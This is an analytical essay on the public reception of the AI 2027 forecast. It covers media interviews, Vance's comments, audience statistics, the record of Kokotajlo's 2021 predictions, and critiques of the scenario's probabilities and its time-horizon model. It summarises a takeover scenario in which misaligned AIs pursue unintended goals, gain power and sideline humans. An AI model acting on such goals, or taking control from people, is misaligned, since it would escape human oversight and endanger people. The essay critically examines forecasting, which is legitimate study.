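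Writers who heard the interview reacted differently. Woodhouse recommended the interview in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, an essay about technology and demonic forces. He wrote that AI 2027 could have been the work of Ted Kaczynski, the anti-technology terrorist, and that it sounded "borderline insane" but wasn't. For Woodhouse, the religious setting made the forecast easier to believe. Brad Littlejohn, who also feared what AI would do to society, wrote that one did not have to be a "doomsday prophet" to worry.

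### Three reasons to take the forecast seriously

The day after the interview, Douthat wrote the Times's Opinion Today newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025). He said he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska, and that Kokotajlo thought events would probably unfold differently. He still gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously, only one of which concerns whether it is true.

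Douthat wrote that AI had kept improving faster than many observers expected, and that aggressive predictions, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. This is a good reason not to dismiss the scenario because it sounds strange. But Douthat named one successful forecast, and he would have had to count the failures too to show that bold forecasts generally do better. He had mentioned a likely failure in the interview, when he talked about how slow self-driving cars had been to work. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions also covered years in which people did AI research. The most dramatic part of AI 2027 depends on AIs doing that research, and nobody had a record of forecasting that.

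Douthat also argued that slower progress would still bring milder forms of the same two problems, a growing sense that humans are obsolete and the chance of a great disaster. That seems right, and it is a reason to care about AI. It supports AI 2027 as a description of what might go wrong but doesn't make the forecast more likely, since someone who thought every date in the scenario was wrong could still accept Douthat's argument.

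Finally, he wrote that many of the rich and powerful people running the AI industry held similarly radical views. He said this was notable even if the beliefs were "unwarranted or deluded", because people who think they are "conjuring gods or demons" may not behave like ordinary businessmen. He did not present their beliefs as evidence that the views are correct, and they are not evidence of that. Executives see unreleased models, which might give their views some weight, but a March article in Fortune (2025) noted that predictions of imminent AGI also helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing and energy. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, told Douthat that you shouldn't take such people's words at face value. But he said that the companies' leaders had for years discussed both dictatorship and losing control of AI, and that they expected AI to supersede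 humanity, although few of them expected to merge with it.

### The sceptical article of 16 May

On the day of the newsletter, the Times also published an article titled "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) listed the article and the Kokotajlo interview as "back-to-back radically contrastive".

The article disputed predictions like that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thought AGI could arrive within a few years. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said that existing systems predict the next word or pixel, which is very different from what people do. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that a system better than humans in one way need not be better in others, and called AI systems "very impressive gadgets". The article attributed claims that AGI would arrive soon to statistical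 extrapolation and "wishful thinking". That is blunt for a news report, and blunter than anything Douthat told Kokotajlo in an interview labeled as opinion. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* reproduced long extracts from the article for its readers to discuss.

Its strongest evidence was a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society. According to the Times, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods behind today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey's wording, which Fortune had quoted in March, was narrower: respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to be enough. AI 2027 relies on AIs finding new designs as well as on scaling, so someone could agree with the majority and still believe the scenario.

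The Times and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how long it would take to develop a new idea. The Times allowed that the missing idea might come tomorrow but said the industry would then need years to develop it. Kokotajlo thought AI would do the developing and finish in months. Frosst and Pinker commented on whether AI can think as people do but did not estimate how much it could speed up research. Kokotajlo did, though his estimates were guesses. A reader of both pieces would have learned that experts disagreed, but not exactly what they disagreed about.

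A few of the article's claims could be tested. One was that machines struggled with challenges unlike those they had seen before. A Slashdot commenter cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best models then scored 4 percent and a panel of humans 100 percent. Leading models passed 50 percent in December 2025, though a test score doesn't settle whether AI is near AGI.

### Robot plumbers and the purpose of life

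Littlejohn replied to the interview in a newsletter essay, *When the Music Stops*. He found the forecast "quite implausible" about how easily computer code could overcome physical obstacles, and even more so political and social ones. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the government would help build a cheap robot plumber, then asked whether most homeowners would let it in. He thought they would keep preferring people for many jobs long after that stopped making economic sense.

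Littlejohn was frightened instead by the social damage AI could do without superintelligence. At two dinner discussions in one week, he had heard the designated optimist concede that AI would soon put a remarkable number of people out of work and concentrate income and power in a small elite. He compared this to Covid-19, which he thought threatened the "body politic" more than individual bodies, because trust was low and politics already bitter. He thought Kokotajlo's doom, like the worst predictions of January 2020, was possible but unlikely. Littlejohn rejects the forecast, but his argument is the same as Douthat's about milder problems. The Covid comparison also slightly weakens the robot plumber objection, since the pandemic showed how quickly people can drop their habits when forced to.

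An essay on Wisdom of Crowds, a site about politics and culture, discussed the end of Kokotajlo's interview without taking a position on whether he was right. Douthat had asked what humanity would be for if work no longer mattered. Kokotajlo said he would try to raise his children to be good and wise, because those things are good in themselves, and then asked Douthat what the purpose of humanity was now. The essayist thought people had postponed that question for too long and had built technology to make work easier without deciding what the work was for. The essayist also thought they might have built something different if they had believed life was about beauty.

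The essayist also concluded that both men expected a void once work disappeared. That description fits Douthat better than Kokotajlo, who imagined people doing game-like things for fun and did not sound troubled by it. The essayist left out the more disturbing exchange, which came a moment later. Douthat suggested that people could explore other worlds, as in Star Trek. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but even in his good future, people would own the expedition and contribute little to it. He said the AIs would have to do the planning, because humans would "only be messing things up".

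### What Vance said about the paper

Douthat's next guest was Vice President JD Vance, whom he interviewed in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inauguration. He published the conversation on 21 May as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). The podcast site Metacast has a long machine-made transcript, which garbles some words but makes the context clear. Immigration and trade take up most of the hour, and AI comes up near the end.

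Douthat called Vance a point person for the administration on AI. He mentioned that his last guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom", and asked how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during Vance's time in office. He also asked about the downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale". Vance was fairly cheerful about jobs. He said there were more bank tellers now than when the cash machine appeared, and that truck drivers might work better hours instead of losing their jobs. Kokotajlo had answered this argument a week earlier, saying that AGI would do the new jobs too, but Vance did not address that. Vance agreed when Douthat observed that he was predicting a relatively slow pace of change.

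Vance worried more about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots and then find real people less satisfying. He also feared AI-driven attacks on communications in space and the collapse of cybersecurity. He had not listened to the podcast, but he then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Vance didn't name AI 2027, but he almost certainly meant it, since Kokotajlo was the previous guest and had discussed it with Douthat. Vance did not say how much of it he had read, what he thought of it or whether it had changed his mind. Douthat told him that if he had read the paper he had the gist, then asked one last question on the subject, which was whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Douthat specified that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario".

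Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development, because if China did not pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full-scale moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Church would.

Vice President Vance had just said he had read the scenario. Douthat twice set human extinction aside, once as apocalyptic and once as Skynet, so Vance never had to say whether he thought that ending was possible.

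Vance's answer about China is close to the reasoning that leads to disaster in AI 2027, where the committee keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind. Vance feared an AI that China controlled, but his answer leaves out an important point in AI 2027, which is that China's AI is misaligned in both endings and does not really serve China. Anyone who wanted the scenario to convince officials that a pause was in America's own interest could reasonably be disappointed. Still, Vance could easily have dismissed the idea of a pause, and he did not.

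Others gave the remark more weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, listed it among the week's news as a surprise "in a good way". It shows that the scenario had reached the White House within seven weeks. It is unclear whether the scenario had any influence there, and Vance's public position on regulation looks much the same before and after the interview. In February he had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). In July, Fortune (2025) reported him telling an audience that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death" they should blame their own leaders. He may have thought differently in private, but nothing he told Douthat shows that.

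Claims about Vance's motives have even less evidence behind them. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet, JD Vance Ponders* later pictured him with the Pope on one shoulder and Peter Thiel, the billionaire who backed his career, on the other. In Rome, Vance spoke warmly of the Church's role in AI, but he mentioned Thiel only in connection with the idea that American rules favor software over physical industry, and he said nothing to suggest that he felt torn. He has since returned to his concern about chatbots. In September 2026, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* reported that he had told a Christian podcaster he was uneasy about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person.

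## Why a dated story drew so many readers

About five million people visited the AI 2027 website in 2025, and one video about the scenario had more views than that. AI 2027 launched with publicity already prepared, but most of its audience came later. The people who built the website and made the videos explain the scenario's success differently.

### The size of the audience

Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors in the first few weeks and reported that 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The total for the year comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that built the website with the authors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, published that total in a December 2025 appeal for donations.

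The most popular video came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes films about the risks of AI. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) retells the plot in about half an hour. 80,000 Hours released the film on 9 July 2025 and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported 8.9 million by December, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) put the number above 10 million the following March.

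| Measure | Figure | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website | Almost 1 million | First few weeks | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Viewers of the Patel interview | 166,000 | First few weeks | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Visitors to the website | About 5 million | December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Hours spent on the website | 745,423 | December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
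| Views of the 80,000 Hours film | 8.9 million | December 2025 | Messinger |
| Hours spent watching that film | About 1.4 million | December 2025 | Messinger |
| Views of the 80,000 Hours film | Over 10 million | March 2026 | Messinger and Floyd |
| People who read or watched something about the scenario | About 100 million | December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |

All these figures come from organizations that wanted the scenario to do well. Most are automatic counts from a website or YouTube channel, but the 100 million is Habryka's own estimate, and he didn't show how he reached it.

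Visits to the website were usually short. By Lightcone's figures, visitors spent an average of about nine minutes each on it over the year, enough to read perhaps 2,000 words, a small part of the scenario. Some people read all of it, so many others must have left almost at once. Similarweb (2025), a web analytics company, estimated that the average visit in October lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds. People also watched the film for about nine minutes per view, but it had so many more views that the public spent nearly twice as much time on it as on the website.

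Much of the audience therefore knew the scenario through somebody else's summary. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute video released on 1 August, used AI tools to recreate scenes from the story. Its description calls the scenario a research paper predicting that AI will "go rogue in 2027" and cause humanity's extinction "within a decade". An Indian news report on the video, Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, changed this to the destruction of all humanity by 2037. In the scenario, AI kills humanity in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Both retellings kept the year 2027, but the BBC's description and the opening of the Indian report omit the second ending and the authors' doubts about the date.

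### Publicity, design and the plot

The launch was well prepared. Roose's column, the Patel interview and a post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, all came out together. In the post, Alexander wrote that he had been volunteering since October, partly on publicity. He compared his part in the interview to that of a "concerned Hollywood actor" who appears beside an expert on famine, and hoped his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo. The AI 2027 team also challenged sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch put up $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.

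This publicity probably accounts for much of the first million visitors. It is a poorer explanation for the other four million, or for the videos in July and August, because by then outsiders were choosing to retell the story.

Habryka credited the website's design for part of the scenario's impact. He gave Lightcone Infrastructure about 30 percent of the credit and mentioned that many other teams had since asked for similar websites. He was fundraising at the time, and nobody can measure such a share, but one early reader's experience lends him some support. Austin Chen, who approved the team's appeal on the funding site Manifund, commented there that an early version had left him "a bit unimpressed" with both the writing and the site. He thought the version launched in April was polished. Both the writing and the site had changed by then, so we can't tell from his comment which mattered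 more.

The website has a panel of charts beside the text that updates as the reader scrolls through the months. The panel became familiar enough that someone put a dancing anime girl in front of it, and a San Francisco bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". The charts, footnotes and supplements also make the story look like the output of a model. This is partly misleading, because the team later estimated that its model of when superhuman coders would arrive had taken about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. A visitor who stayed for nine minutes could see that the story had research behind it but had no time to check it.

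Kokotajlo's history gave reporters another reason to listen. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he risked losing millions of dollars in shares. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave the project a small donation, wrote on the AI Futures Project's fundraising page (2025) that he thought the reputation this gave Kokotajlo would help the team get attention from the public and policymakers.

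In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo pointed to the leading AI companies, saying that AI 2027 seemed less wild to people inside them, many of whom expected something like it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were already saying that vastly more capable AI was a few years away, and Kokotajlo wanted the world to see what that might mean. Their statements made the scenario harder to dismiss as one man's fantasy, but they can't explain why this forecast in particular spread, because every other forecaster in 2025 could cite them too.

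80,000 Hours listed more than a dozen possible reasons for its film's success, including its "cinematic" look, the charm of its presenter, former actor Aric Floyd, and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. It also noted that a story keeps people watching. The organization first promoted the film in its newsletter, which went to 500,000 people, but the share of people who clicked on the film rose afterward, so YouTube was finding viewers who liked it more than the newsletter's subscribers did.

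The same team's next film helps to separate the appeal of the subject from that of the production. It was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which had called itself "MechaHitler". Including staff time, the Grok film cost about $174,000 and the AI 2027 film about $160,000. The Grok film had 2.7 million views by December, so good production could evidently attract millions of views without AI 2027. The AI 2027 film had more than three times as many, though it had been out for three months longer. Viewers also shared it more, with about 4 percent of its traffic coming from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1 percent for the Grok film.

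The other comparison comes from Mithuna, a YouTuber with a smaller channel, whose video about AI 2027 got 8.1 times her usual number of views. Her audience and style presumably had not changed much, so this is better evidence that the subject itself attracted viewers. But it is only one video, and it was picked as an example of success by 80,000 Hours, which would have been less likely to notice an AI 2027 video that flopped.

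It is harder to say whether the plot or the prediction attracted people. Matt Reardon criticized the 80,000 Hours film for not making an argument, and thought the Grok film was better in this respect. Perhaps the lack of an argument was part of the 80,000 Hours film's appeal, since viewers can follow spies, a leaked memo and a committee vote without deciding whether AI research will speed up twenty-five-fold. But the film also opens with reasons to believe the man who wrote the story.

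### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

That opening relies on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote it one year at a time up to 2026, much as he and his co-authors later wrote AI 2027.

Alexander began his launch post with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. "He got it all right," he wrote, then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted. An AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The predicted wave of AI propaganda had not arrived. The script of 80,000 Hours' film repeats the praise without the exceptions. Floyd tells viewers that Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, $100 million training runs, chip export controls and AI that reasons in writing before it answers, and that he is known for being "very early and very right". Floyd counts the export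 controls as a success without mentioning that the predicted date was off by more than a year. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, an 80,000 Hours page promoting the film, also gives the 2021 post as a reason to take the new scenario seriously.

The fullest check of the post is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025), which came out two months before AI 2027. Spicer extracted 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and graded each one.

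| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

This is an impressive record for a story whose author did not expect every part to come true. Spicer especially admired the prediction that AI companies would earn back their training costs by 2023, and the estimate of how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. None of the wrong predictions was foolish, since each went beyond what most experts then believed. But Kokotajlo was less accurate about later years, getting seven of nine predictions fully right for the first year and seven of sixteen for the third.

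The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, mostly followed intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Another careful reader could grade differently. For example, one of the post's best predictions, according to Spicer, was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Collier (2026) counted it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, because companies had trained some bigger models that year.

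Spicer skimmed the list and got the impression that the technical predictions had been more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo's answers to Collier fit that impression. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political camps, one of them built by a coalition of Mormons. He told her he had "basically missed this", and that he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political opinions, though he thought the size of the effect was still unknown. He had also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

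The division isn't perfect, since Kokotajlo foresaw the fight over chip exports, which is politics, and got a technical route wrong. He thought companies would produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used math, coding and web research instead. He also underestimated how quickly people would take up chatbots. Still, by December 2026 *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) had gone through the post claim by claim and also found that, in general, the technical forecasts had held up and most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. Nardo thought this was because progress in AI had followed steady trends that a forecaster could extend, whereas nobody can predict an arms race or a public backlash that way.

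Journalists who cited the 2021 post as a general credential overstated what it showed. The post is decent evidence that Kokotajlo can tell which AI techniques will come next, but much weaker evidence for the Chinese theft, the committee's 6–4 vote and the treaty between two AIs, the parts that made AI 2027 such a good story. Nardo found a similar pattern in AI 2027 itself. Its technical forecasts were roughly on track, but AI 2027 had also predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals were still competing.

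Luck must also have played some part. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned about the obvious next step for each technology and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". One critic, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, bet the team $800 against its $100 that by April 2028 AI 2027 would prove less accurate than the 2021 post. At those odds, he needed about an 89 percent chance of winning to break even.

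### Experiments on imagination and stories

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Just before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. He found a similar effect when people imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Carroll attributed this to people judging an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

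AI 2027 describes an AI takeover in enough detail that readers don't have to imagine one themselves. Before April 2025, most people who had heard of an AI takeover probably had only a vague idea of one, or remembered The Terminator. The scenario named a company, described a theft and gave a month for each event. Such detail can even make a story seem more likely than a less specific version of it. This is an error, known as the conjunction fallacy, because added details can never make a story more probable.

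Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied absorption, which they called transportation, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They ran four experiments, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. In one story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers then reported how absorbed they had been and answered questions about the world, such as how common attacks like this are. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and they marked fewer passages when asked to pick out any that rang untrue.

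People who already agree with a story might find it more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this in their last experiment by giving some readers instructions that made them less absorbed in the story. Those readers' beliefs changed less, which suggests that absorption caused at least some of the change. Labeling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

If this holds for AI 2027, the authors' warnings that events might be slower would have had little effect on an absorbed reader. But no published experiment seems to have tested the scenario, or one like it, on readers, so the explanation rests on an imperfect analogy. Carroll asked about an election with two easily pictured results, and Green and Brock's participants were not reading a story because a friend had sent it to them. Nanda's comment on the funding page suggests a more limited effect. He found AI 2027 "scarily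 plausible" but still thought it was substantially faster than he would predict.

These experiments are also about belief, so they help explain why someone who read the scenario might be convinced by it, but not why so many people read it. Convinced readers may have sent the story to other people, which would fit the film's higher rate of sharing. 80,000 Hours conceded that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed what they did.

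### Two essays and a stock market scare

Other writers had reached a wide audience without telling a story. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay, and launched it with a long interview on Patel's podcast. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, recalls the essay as influential and lists among its main predictions AGI by 2027 and an unavoidable AI race between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner had almost every advantage that Kokotajlo had ten months later, including the 2027 date, but he made his case with graphs and arguments.

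Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" had no plot either. It described how powerful AI, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026, might compress decades of medical progress into a few years. People in the industry and many journalists read it because he ran Anthropic.

These essays show that an insider with a bold claim can get plenty of attention without telling a story. Without comparable audience figures for them, it is impossible to say how much the plot added to AI 2027's readership. The plot probably mattered most for the videos. AI 2027 already contained scenes that the BBC could recreate, while a film of "Situational Awareness" would have needed someone to invent them.

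Another dated story drew many readers without an AI insider as its author. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, neither of whom was known as an AI researcher. In their scenario, AI agents take over so much office work that American unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 percent from its peak. Output keeps growing, but the people who have lost their jobs cannot afford to buy it. The report had millions of views within days, and newspapers blamed it for a fall in the shares of large technology and financial companies.

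Van Geelen and Shah's story, like AI 2027, had a year in its title and a sequence of events, but neither man had worked at OpenAI and nobody dies in their scenario. Its success suggests that a dated story can spread on other credentials. Van Geelen already wrote one of the most popular finance newsletters on Substack, and their readers had money at stake. The evidence that the story moved the market is mostly timing, and the South China Morning Post reported that investors in China had shrugged it off.

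Economics writers quickly attacked the report. An Economist article argued that its economics were wrong, and a Financial Times headline called them "extreme and improbable". Van Geelen and Shah had called their work a thought exercise, not a prediction, but an investor did not have to believe the story to act on it. Someone who had never considered the crash it described, and who now gave it a 5 percent chance, would expect to lose about 2 percent more than before, which is reason enough to sell some shares.

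## The charge that it was science fiction presented as forecasting

Economics writers attacked the Citrini report for its economics, but critics of AI 2027 more often called it science fiction. Even Roose, who thought the exercise worth doing, used the phrase. The phrase covered four separate complaints. Some critics meant that charts and footnotes made a story look like research. Others meant that a long chain of specific events almost never comes true. Some checked the numbers in the supplements and thought they did not support the story. Still others suspected that the story helped AI companies and people who wanted a race with China. When Farhadi told Roose that the forecast didn't seem grounded in scientific evidence, he could have meant almost any of these.

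### The look of science

Gary Marcus, who had read a small part of the scenario in draft, wrote a long essay against it after Vance mentioned the paper. Marcus enjoyed AI 2027 as a thriller and suggested that Netflix buy the rights. But he complained that it was "crafted to look like science", with clickable graphs and many citations, as in Michael Crichton's novels. He thought the paper used storytelling techniques in place of forecasting, and he thanked the novelist Ewan Morrison for helping him spot them.

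One of these techniques is a change of subject. When the story reaches Agent-3, it turns from how the model works to the president's advisers, who have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent. A reader who has just seen officials take Agent-3 seriously is less likely to ask how anyone built it. Marcus also noticed that the language starts neutral and becomes emotional, describing the AIs as if they were people.

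Marcus argued that AI 2027 never explains how each agent leads to the next. In the scenario, Agent-2 improves because data centers run day and night to produce synthetic data (training material made by AI). Marcus granted that this works for math and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to make reliable synthetic data about questions such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that is superhuman at everything, but a weaker one to the early part of the plot, which only needs an AI that is superhuman at coding.

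He was less fair about Agent-3. He quoted the scenario's description of "neuralese recurrence", in which an AI reasons in a richer internal form instead of written words, and dismissed the term with "whatever that is". Researchers at Meta had published an experimental version in December 2024. He also compared "iterated distillation and amplification" to the positronic brain in Star Trek. In this technique, an AI spends a long time on a problem and then trains a faster version of itself to reach the same answer directly. A form of it had already produced superhuman players of the board game Go. Both ideas existed before the scenario, though AI 2027 assumed that they would work on a far larger scale by early 2027.

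A forecaster can't reasonably be expected to explain exactly how Agent-3 works, because anyone who could do that could start building it. For decades, people in the computer industry predicted faster chips by extending a trend, without knowing which inventions would keep it going. But a forecast that doesn't explain how the advances will happen depends heavily on its trend, so the numbers in the supplements matter more than they would if the story included that explanation.

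Kokotajlo and colleagues could answer the charge of presenting science fiction as forecasting by pointing to their front page, where they called the story a best guess and one of many possible futures. A chart in their note explaining why they expected a superhuman coder in early 2027 was harder to defend. It showed AI's measured abilities rising along a steep curve that did not come from the team's forecasting model. It also showed the newest AI at twice its measured ability and left out the two oldest, whose results would have made the fit look worse.

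Alexander described a later version of the chart as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted a new result on it as consistent with that prediction. After a critic pressed them, Kokotajlo and Lifland apologized and agreed that the curve did not closely represent their model, which they blamed on a lack of polish. A reader who compared new AI models with the curve was therefore not testing the forecast, so Marcus was right that this part of the work only looked scientific.

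### A long chain of events

Marcus also called the scenario a house of "improbable longshots". He supposed that it needed eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. He put the chance of all eight at about four in 100 billion and concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

He had in mind an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of people chose the second. But the second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

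Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe, even though the prediction now required both events to happen.

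AI 2027 is full of such reasons. The theft of Agent-2 explains why the American lead is small, and the small lead explains why the committee votes to continue. Each event makes the next more believable, but each added event makes the whole sequence less likely. The table shows how quickly the probability falls if every event has the same chance of happening once the earlier ones have.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight | Chance of all ten |
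|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 35% |
| 80% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion | About 1 in 10 trillion |

A reader who gives each of ten steps an 80 percent chance should still expect the whole story to fail about nine times in ten. But the table also shows that Marcus's tiny final probability comes mostly from his choice of 5 percent. He complained that the authors had not estimated a probability for each longshot, but he gave all eight the same 5 percent, which he called generous, without estimating any of them.

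Assuming that the steps are independent also lowers his answer. Lifland gave Filan a reason to think that two of the biggest steps are linked. If AI automates coding very soon, that will show that the job took less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, and the rest of the way to superintelligence will probably take less too. If two steps each have a 20 percent chance and are unrelated, the chance of both is 4 percent. If the first raises the chance of the second to 60 percent, the chance of both is 12 percent.

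Marcus was also calculating the chance of a very specific ending, in which humanity is gone and AI has bred tame, human-like creatures to replace it. Lifland told Filan that even if a misaligned AI were in charge, he put the chance of it killing everyone at less than 50 percent, and that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He thought an AI that cared about humans even slightly might keep them alive, because doing so would require very little of it.

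As Filan pointed out, whatever really happens will also include many unlikely events. In February 2026 the American defense secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for companies connected to foreign adversaries, because the company had refused some of the Pentagon's terms. That would have seemed far-fetched in a story written in 2024. So the low probability of a detailed story doesn't show that its general outcome is improbable.

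The best reply to Marcus is that many paths could lead to the same outcome. China doesn't have to steal Agent-2 for OpenBrain to fear a rival, since DeepCent could catch up by itself or a second American company could be close behind. The outcome could also be the same if the committee voted 8–2 or never met. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole story has an 11 percent chance. But if other events could replace seven of those steps, so that only three are necessary on every path, the outcome has a 51 percent chance.

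This reply fails for the steps that every path requires. For an AI takeover of the kind in AI 2027, AI must become able to do AI research without people, it must have goals that its developers did not intend and fail to correct, and it must gain enough power to act on them. Someone who gives each of these a 20 percent chance will put the takeover below 1 percent, however many paths lead to it. Marcus did dispute one of the necessary steps. He wrote that no existing language model had personality or drives in any deep sense, and he cited Steven Pinker's view that machines are very unlikely ever to choose to enslave people. Marcus himself thought such a choice possible but far from certain. This is a better argument against the takeover than his multiplication because it applies to every path.

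The reply also doesn't justify the date. Max Harms warned in his essay for MIRI that a story built from the most plausible next steps leaves out unlikely delays. If a project has ten stages, each with an 80 percent chance of finishing on time and a 20 percent chance of finishing six months late, the chance of no delay is only 11 percent, and the average delay is a year. The method therefore tends to produce a story that moves faster than its authors expect, as Alexander had acknowledged at the launch.

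Marcus made the same point about dates in words: if one longshot arrives late, everything after it is delayed. He had less support for putting the likely delay at "years if not decades", since the length of a delay doesn't follow from that argument. He relied on past failures, such as the promises of driverless cars by 2017 and a quick end to AI hallucinations, and expected systems like Agent-1 to remain demos "for years". That prediction did badly. By early 2026, according to Filan, the best models could complete half of the software tasks that take skilled people about 14 hours. The scenario was wrong by less, in the other direction. Its authors later put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts.

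### The curve behind the date

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a very long critique of the model behind the scenario's date. Unlike Marcus, titotal went through the code.

The simpler of the team's two models starts with a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives AIs tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic required success 80 percent of the time instead. In March 2025 the best result by that standard was 15 minutes.

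METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. They also had to estimate the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic estimated a month and a half of working time, and Lifland estimated ten years.

The two forecasters then considered whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland thought there was a 45 percent chance that they would, and Jurkovic 40 percent. In that case, each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. However many doublings there are, their total length can never pass a fixed limit:

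4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve fits infinitely many doublings into ten times the first interval, or 45 months. Counted from March 2025, that period ends in December 2028, and by then the curve has passed a horizon of any length, including a month or a century. The formula does not include the 15-minute starting horizon.

The next table applies this curve to the two forecasters' requirements, leaving out the model's other adjustments.

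| Horizon needed | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | About 10 | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | About 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

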